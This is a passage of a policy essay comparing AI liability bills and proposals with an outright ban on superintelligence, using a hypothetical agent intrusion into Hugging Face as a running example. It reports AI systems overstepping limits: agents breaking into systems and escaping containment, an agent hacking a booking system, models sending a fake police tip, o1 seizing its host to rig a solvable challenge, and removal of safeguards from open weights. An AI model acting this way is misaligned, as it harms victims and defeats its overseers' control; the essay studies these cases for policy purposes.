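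A negligence claim could fail because the loss is purely financial, even where the carelessness is obvious. Ramakrishnan would let victims recover economic losses when a model behaves much as a serious human wrongdoer would, and breaking into a company's systems fits that description well. Ohm's strict liability proposal, as LaCasse reports it, covers serious injuries and deaths connected with AI cyberattacks, so Hugging Face would recover nothing under it, but Ohm also wants Congress to let victims sue under the hacking law.

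OpenAI would have two technical objections under the AI LEAD Act. First, the bill defines design to include testing, but under another clause a design must be defective at the time of sale or distribution, and the agents were still in development. Second, the bill gives the right to sue to "an individual", while its separate definition of a "person" includes companies. This may be a drafting mistake, since the relevant section is headed "harm to business or consumer", but Hugging Face might have to rely on an attorney general to sue until Congress fixed it. The bill could even apply to the real intrusion. *Aligning Incentives for Leadership, Excellence, and Advancement in Development (AI LEAD) Act*, the Senate Judiciary Committee's section-by-section summary, states that the bill would cover lawsuits filed after enactment over earlier harm, within four years of the victim discovering the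 harm and its cause.

Other incidents that year would fall under different proposals. At the hearing, according to 葉, Hawley cited attacks on the US Departments of Commerce and Education, the Securities and Exchange Commission, the Australian government, companies and universities. Hawley and Murphy's bill would cover unauthorised access to a government system. The ARCH Act would cover it only if it significantly disrupted critical infrastructure, which looking at files does not. Stanciuc also reports that Anthropic's models sent a fake tip to police during testing. If officers had raided an innocent person's home because of it, that person would have had no claim under a law limited to hacking, but would have had one under Aguirre's regime and probably under the CLAIM Act.

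### When a user gives the order

Suppose that OpenAI had released the agent, and a customer told it to break into Hugging Face and steal the data. Existing hacking law applies to the customer, because they intended the crime. Whether OpenAI should also pay is harder to decide, and it matters because a customer with $5,000 in the bank could not cover much of the harm.

In a negligence case, OpenAI would argue that the customer's crime was the real cause. Courts often accept this argument if the crime was unforeseeable, but AI developers test their models for hacking ability because they expect people to misuse it. Hugging Face would then have to show that better safeguards would have stopped the customer. If the customer could have done the same with another company's agent, OpenAI's carelessness may have made no difference.

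Aguirre's rule makes OpenAI liable for the whole loss, whatever the customer intended, while the customer remains liable under ordinary law. Under the AI LEAD Act, a product can be defective if it is unreasonably dangerous when people misuse it in a foreseeable way, and a user who deliberately misuses it is liable as if he were the developer. But when the developer and the user both contributed to the harm, the bill makes each liable for "the portion of harm caused by that person's conduct". If the loss were $10 million and a court assigned 70% to the customer and 30% to OpenAI, Hugging Face would collect $3 million from OpenAI and little from the customer. Under Aguirre's rule, it would collect all $10 million from OpenAI.

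Misuse matters even more when the harm is catastrophic. At the same hearing, Kurt Gaudette of the security company Dragos described an attacker who used an AI model against a water utility, 葉 reports. If such an attack cut off a city's water, the ARCH Act would apply because the attack had disrupted critical infrastructure. The bill does not mention misuse directly, so the developer would argue that the attacker, not the model, had caused the harm. The institute's bioweapon example shows that it wants developers to pay in these cases, and one added sentence in the bill would make that explicit. If the attack caused $1 billion of property damage in a state with SB 3444, a developer that had published its reports and had not been reckless would owe nothing. The victims could sue only the attacker and anyone else who had been careless, such as the utility.

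Some users intend no harm. Axios' *Making companies liable could rein in runaway AI* (2026) describes an Australian who asked an agent to get him into a full fitness class. The agent allegedly hacked the booking system and removed someone else. The man made an ordinary request and the agent chose the unlawful means, so this is closer to the Hugging Face intrusion than to misuse. He would probably not be liable under Hawley and Murphy's bill unless he had reason to expect the agent to do something like this. Pearson (2026) would go further and protect end users from negligence claims, arguing that AI models are too complex and unpredictable for users to know what care requires. That protection is fair to the man in this case, but it should at least exclude recklessness, such as when a company gives an agent access to its payment system and ignores a month of warnings.

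### When a stranger modifies a published model

Suppose a company publishes a frontier model's weights, and a stranger removes the model's safeguards and uses the resulting agent to attack Hugging Face. The company cannot see what the agent is doing or switch it off. Investigators may be unable to tell which model the agent came from, and if they can, the company will blame the stranger's changes.

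Most of the proposals would not excuse a developer because someone else modified its model if the modification was foreseeable, and removing safeguards plainly is. 葉 notes that people can strip the safety restrictions from open-weight models. Under the AI LEAD Act, a modification excuses the developer from strict liability only if the developer did not authorise or reasonably anticipate it and it was the sole cause of the harm. The Frontier AI Product Liability Act also requires the developer to prove this. Routine fine-tuning does not count as a substantial alteration, nor does any change that the developer should have known the release would enable. Under Hawley and Murphy's standard of reasonable precautions, a jury might decide that safeguards anyone can remove are not reasonable, which would make publishing the weights of an expert hacking model careless in itself.

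The AI LEAD Act is less clear about whether the stranger is liable, because its clause on modification applies to the same unanticipated changes that would excuse the developer. Removing safeguards might therefore not make the stranger liable as a developer, but deliberately misusing the agent to attack Hugging Face would.

The ARCH Act would not cover the attack on Hugging Face, but it has a special rule for larger disasters. A developer that publishes a model's weights would be strictly liable for reasonably foreseeable catastrophic harm from any use or modified version of the model for five years after release. If it published the weights on 1 March 2027, it would be liable for such disasters until 1 March 2032. Victims would have six years from discovering their injury to sue. The stranger would be exempt from the Act, having never trained anything near 10²⁶ FLOP, but could still be liable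 under the hacking law or for negligence.

The Act's special rule for published weights may be narrower than its rule for models that stay on the developer's servers, although it appears generous to victims. The general clause covers all catastrophic harm caused by a frontier model, without mentioning foreseeability or setting a five-year limit. If that clause also applies to published weights, the special rule adds nothing. A court would therefore probably read the special rule as a limit, which would give developers lighter liability for the kind of release they cannot reverse. A time limit is partly justified because a five-year-old model is likely to be weak compared with newer ones and its developer needs some certainty. But the weights will be no less dangerous to a hospital that still runs old software. A better limit would end liability only once the developer could show that the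 model no longer added to what attackers could do with other tools.

Under Aguirre's regime, Hugging Face could recover all its losses from the original developer as well as from the stranger if the modified system had all three traits and the developer could not rely on a safe harbour earned before the stranger changed the model. The developer's responsibility would have no time limit.

European law is less clear about liability for openly released models. The revised directive exempts free and open-source software supplied outside a commercial activity, so a hobbyist who publishes a model is exempt. A company that publishes weights to attract customers to its paid services would have trouble claiming the exemption. A manufacturer that builds a free model into a commercial product is liable for defects in the whole product, including the model.

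Many of the best open-weight models come from China, so an American harmed by one may win a case and still collect nothing. The AI LEAD Act would require foreign developers to appoint an agent in the United States to receive legal papers, and would ban those without one from deploying their systems there, but the agent would not pay damages. The bill's rule on deployers would be more useful, because an American company running an unreachable developer's model could have to pay what that developer would have owed. This would give the company a strong reason to test the model before offering it to anyone. The ARCH Act would exempt the same company, leaving victims with a claim only against the foreign developer.

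## Liability compared with prohibition

Most of these bills would let a company build any system and pay for some of the harm afterwards, whereas a prohibition would stop it from building certain systems no matter how much it was willing to pay.

In 1972 the legal scholars Guido Calabresi and Douglas Melamed gave a general account of the choice between liability and prohibition. Suppose a developer wants to test a hacking agent that may damage a hospital's network. If a property rule protects the hospital, the developer needs its consent, and the hospital can ask for $50 million or refuse. If a liability rule protects it, the developer can run the test without consent but must pay for any damage at a value set by a court, perhaps $2 million. Calabresi and Melamed also described inalienability rules, which forbid a sale even if the owner is willing. A ban on superintelligence is closest to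 an inalienability rule, because nobody could sell permission to build it.

The usual argument for liability rules is that bargaining fails when too many people have to agree. Deploying an agent that could attack any computer on the internet would require the consent of billions of people, and any one of them could block it. Damages remove the need for prior consent, but they work only if a court can value the loss and someone survives to collect the money.

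In rare cases, courts prohibit a dangerous activity instead of relying on damages. *Safety and Health Regulation* describes a case in which a railway objected to mining that might make the ground sink under its trains. The court agreed that damages paid afterwards were not an adequate remedy when lives were at stake. Governments usually try to prevent accidents through regulation rather than court orders.

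### Shavell's four tests

In *Liability for Harm Versus Regulation of Safety*, Shavell (1983) identified four factors that should decide between liability and regulation: who knows more about the risk, whether the injurer could pay for the harm, whether the injurer might never face a lawsuit, and what each system costs to run.

For systems that combine high autonomy, generality and intelligence, the developer's knowledge is a reason to prefer liability to prohibition, though a weaker one than usual. The developer knows its model and the cost of each safeguard far better than an official would. But neither has experience of catastrophes, and the government knows some things that the developer doesn't. *We Need an International Treaty to Ban Superintelligence* (Miotti, 2026) quotes the head of the US National Security Agency as saying that Anthropic's Mythos model broke into almost all of the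 agency's classified systems within hours, which Anthropic could hardly have found out by itself.

No developer has enough assets to pay for the worst harms, which is a strong reason to prefer regulation to liability. *Product Safety Regulation and the Law of Torts* also favours regulation when companies cannot pay for the harm they cause.

A developer is fairly unlikely to escape a lawsuit over an agent that runs on its own servers, but much more likely to escape one over a model whose weights it has published. Courts could compensate by raising damages, but a developer cannot pay more than it owns, so regulation also does better on this test for the largest accidents.

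Liability is normally cheaper to administer than prohibition, since courts act only after an accident, while a regulator has to check everyone. *Product Safety Regulation and the Law of Torts* makes this argument for very unlikely events. The argument is much weaker for advanced AI, because only a few companies build the most advanced systems, and a disaster with thousands of victims would be very expensive to litigate.

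Shavell concluded that governments should directly constrain activities that seriously endanger health or the environment. *A Model of the Socially Optimal Use of Liability and Regulation* (1983) showed that liability would still be useful alongside the constraints. Liability alone is too weak when people can escape being sued or cannot pay, but regulators know too little to set the right level of care for everyone. For example, suppose two agents look the same to a regulator, but one causes $10 million of expected harm a year and the other $200 million. A $50 million safeguard would halve the harm from either, preventing $5 million of harm a year in the first case and $100 million in the second.

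| Policy | Who installs the safeguard | Net gain to society |
|---|---|---|
| Regulator requires it | Both developers | 5 + 100 − 50 − 50 = $5 million |
| Strict liability; developers expect to pay for all the harm | Only the developer of the dangerous agent | 100 − 50 = $50 million |
| Strict liability; developers expect to pay for 40% of the harm | Neither | 0 |

The regulator's rule wastes $45 million on the safer agent. Liability does better if developers expect to pay for more than half the harm. A government could also combine the two, requiring a cheaper minimum safeguard from every developer and relying on liability to make the more dangerous developer do more.

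Bans and licences are both direct constraints, so none of this proves that a ban is better. A ban makes sense only if no known precaution would make the system worth its risk, or if nobody could check that the developer had taken the necessary precautions.

### What a ban has to define

*A Narrow Path*, a 2024 plan for dealing with the risk of human extinction from AI, sets out a detailed proposal for a ban. It comes from ControlAI, a non-profit that Andrea Miotti founded and runs. In the first of the plan's three phases, countries would pass laws to keep anyone from building superintelligence for 20 years. They would then set up international institutions to stop rivalry between states from undoing those laws. Finally, they would develop the science needed to build powerful AI under human control.

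The laws in the first phase would have to meet four conditions:

- AI systems do not improve other AI systems.
- No AI system can break out of its environment.
- No AI system is "unbounded", which means that its developer must be able to say in advance what it will not be able to do.
- No AI system reaches a superhuman level at general tasks.

The best argument for liability is that it avoids drawing some of the lines that a prohibition requires. *Critique of The Narrow Path* (2024) finds the second and third conditions reasonable but objects to the first. Under the plan, an AI assistant could correct a programmer's typos or write trivial functions, but it could not play a major role in developing AI. Much ordinary programming falls in between. An assistant may write a whole function that the programmer could have written more slowly, and it is unclear when the time saved becomes a major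 contribution. According to the critique, any such boundary is likely to be either too strict to implement or too weak to be useful.

In *Andrea Miotti on a Narrow Path to Safe, Transformative AI*, a Future of Life Institute podcast episode from the same period, Miotti limits the condition to "found systems", which developers obtain through mathematical optimisation instead of writing them by hand. This limit exempts most ordinary software but still covers every modern language model, so it does not settle how much help is too much. Miotti would leave the borderline cases to the courts.

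Under strict liability, a developer could use AI to write any amount of its code but would have to pay damages if the resulting system hurt someone. Aguirre's rule still requires definitions of autonomy, generality and intelligence. But a judge can apply them to a specific system after an accident, whereas a company subject to a ban needs to know whether a project is legal before starting work on it.

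Mistakes in the definition also do less damage under a liability rule than under a ban. If a legislature wrongly includes a harmless agent, strict liability makes the agent more expensive, but the developer, who usually knows most about the system, can still decide that it is worth releasing. A ban would keep anyone from using it.

A country can also adopt strict liability on its own. Aguirre notes in Keep the Future Human that developers can generally get around a national ban by moving elsewhere, so he thinks most prohibitions need international agreement. Liability has the same weakness when a foreign developer has no assets that the country's courts can reach, but it can still work against companies that want to do business there.

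### Why damages may not be enough

Supporters of a ban point out that AI companies already have an incentive to avoid causing human extinction, because their own staff would die too. Several of their leaders have publicly acknowledged the danger, yet the companies continue to build more powerful systems. Miotti accepts on the podcast that there is "a strong case" for liability, but he doubts that stronger incentives would be enough, because competition, rogue actors and accidents would remain even if every company meant well.

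Liability also leaves the decision to each company separately. Suppose ten companies could build a dangerous system, and the threat of damages gives each of them a 90% chance of deciding against it. If they decide independently, the chance that all ten hold back is:

0.9¹⁰ ≈ 35%

To give a 90% chance that nobody builds the system, liability would have to deter each company with a probability of about 99%. The company most likely to go ahead is one that underestimates the risk, or is rich or reckless enough to accept it. A ban does not depend on the company's own estimate of the risk, although a reckless company might also break the law. Its advantage is that the authorities can shut down a data centre before harm occurs.

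Damages also work badly when nobody can estimate the harm and there is no second chance. In RUSI's *The Case for Banning Superintelligent AI, Before It's Too Late*, the former British defence secretary Des Browne compares superintelligence with the first nuclear test in 1945. Some of the scientists had worried that the explosion might ignite the atmosphere, and they went ahead after calculating that this was extraordinarily unlikely. Developers of superintelligence have no comparable calculation, so neither a court nor an insurer could price the risk sensibly.

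This argument is much stronger for superintelligence than for an agent that could do at most a few billion dollars of damage. A large developer could pay for that damage, and everyone would learn from the accident.

Miotti would nevertheless forbid some abilities well below superintelligence, because they could defeat every other safeguard. A limit on what an AI system may do is useless if the system can leave the environment where the limit applies. Miotti cites a 2024 test in which OpenAI gave its o1 model a broken computer security challenge. The model gained control of the machine that hosted the challenge and started a new copy of the challenge that it could solve. It got past one layer of containment but did not leave the server.

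The agents that reached Hugging Face in July 2026 went much further. Under Aguirre's rule, OpenAI would probably have paid for the damage and could have kept using the model. Under *A Narrow Path*, it would have had to remove or restrain the model's ability to escape, or give up the model. That is a severe requirement for an incident in which nobody was hurt, but it addresses the danger, whereas the damages would have been trivial for OpenAI.

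The 2026 article explains how countries could enforce a ban. The Taiwanese company TSMC makes almost all of the most advanced AI chips, using machines that only the Dutch company ASML builds. Large data centres are also hard to hide. The Federation of American Scientists used freely available satellite images to follow the construction of one in the United Arab Emirates from 2024 to 2025. If a country outside the agreement tried to build superintelligence, the members could respond with export controls or sanctions.

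Miotti admits that the US government has little interest in international cooperation, and he warns that better algorithms and chips could make monitoring impossible within a few years. This warning seems justified. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish says the company trained most of its 2026 Claude models with less than 10²⁶ FLOP, a tenth of Aguirre's cap, and that much of the recent progress came from better algorithms.

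A national ban could also be easy to evade if it depended on intent. ControlAI's *The Direct Institutional Plan* recommends that countries ban the "deliberate development" of superintelligence. A company could claim it was only trying to build a better office assistant. The plan would also prohibit certain dangerous capabilities, which should catch some of these cases. Strict liability avoids this problem because the developer is liable for the harm its system causes, regardless of what it intended to build.

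### Aguirre's position

Aguirre supports both approaches. In a footnote to *Keep the Future Human*, he endorses *A Narrow Path* but adds that it would take even more political will and coordination than his own plan. He wants governments to prohibit superintelligence, with definitions as crisp as possible and rules that inspectors can verify. He prefers to have strong institutions manage powerful general systems, which have more grey areas. His plan prohibits systems mainly through compute caps and uses liability as one of the tools for managing those that remain.

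Aguirre also thinks it would be wise to forbid intrinsically dangerous AI development. His examples include systems that replicate and evolve, can improve themselves autonomously, are deliberately deceptive, or are "designed to escape enclosure". This last ban is narrower than the one in *A Narrow Path*, which covers any system able to escape, even if it was not designed to. As far as anyone knows, OpenAI did not design its agents to break out, so Aguirre's ban would probably not have applied to them.

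In another footnote, Aguirre warns against building a system first and deciding afterwards whether it is too dangerous, because the company that paid for it will want to use it and someone may leak or steal it. This weakens his case for liability, since a liability rule allows this order of events. His remedy is the injunction, which works as a property rule within the liability regime because the developer cannot continue by offering to pay once a judge has ordered a halt.

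Aguirre considers liability the wrong mechanism for preventing large-scale risks to the public, so he compares AI with aviation and medicines, which have their own regulators in most countries. A drug company may have to pay patients its product injures, but it also needs approval before it can sell the product. He wants the same combination for advanced AI, with liability coming first.

### Whether liability was faster

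In March 2025 Aguirre wrote that regulation might take too long, and that liability could work "on a much faster timescale". By early December 2026, none of the American proposals for strict liability described above had become law, but California and Illinois had passed some regulation, in the form of laws on independent AI assessors and audits.

Direct restrictions were faster still. According to Miotti, Anthropic withheld Mythos from wide release in April 2026 because of its hacking abilities, and the Trump administration then issued an executive order that set up voluntary pre-release reviews of AI models. When Anthropic released a scaled-back version, Fable 5, the administration used export controls to bar foreign nationals from using the two models, and Anthropic had to disable both. All of this had happened by 24 June, when the article appeared.

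The government could act within weeks because it already had legal power over exports. That power was suited to a short emergency, and Anthropic had a successor, Fable 5.2, on the market by November. Still, the episode suggests that speed depends more on whether the necessary law already exists than on the choice between liability and prohibition. Negligence law exists, but both Aguirre's strict liability and a permanent ban would need a new statute.

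Congress may deal with liability and prohibition together. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) describes negotiations over a bill that would require developers to design their products to prevent catastrophic risks and let the government block the release of models it judged unsafe. Companies could challenge the government's decisions in court. If Congress passed both measures together, liability would not come before prohibition. The draft would also override state AI laws, which could stop states from adopting the ARCH Act, but the senators had not published a text by mid-September.

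The Trump administration prefers liability, but not the kind Aguirre proposed. Eastland (2026), in *Trump's AI Liability Push Opens Blame Game for Models Gone Rogue*, reports that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and the former White House AI adviser David Sacks think existing liability law would work better than new rules. President Trump rejected new safeguards and said the Justice Department should step in if models got out of hand. On 9 October the administration's new AI task force told companies to disclose incidents immediately and repair any harm, but did not specify a penalty.

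According to Stanciuc, Bessent told Congress in September that safety is best guaranteed if "the creators are liable for what they build and generate". Read literally, that is strict liability, since Bessent did not mention carelessness. But existing law mostly requires victims to prove negligence or a defect, and Eastland found few precedents on how careful AI companies must be or who pays for the damage a rogue agent causes. A careful developer could therefore release a dangerous agent without a licence and owe nothing to the people the agent harms.

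Aguirre wanted liability to protect the public while governments wrote regulations. The administration treats liability as a reason not to write them. The lack of regulations also weakens liability, because courts often treat a broken safety rule as evidence of negligence. Without such rules, each jury has to decide how securely a company should have contained its agent.

Aguirre proposes liability first, but a government that has adopted it may decide that it has done enough. A legislature could reduce this risk by putting both steps in the same statute. Strict liability would start at once, and after a fixed date, releasing a system with all three traits would require a licence.
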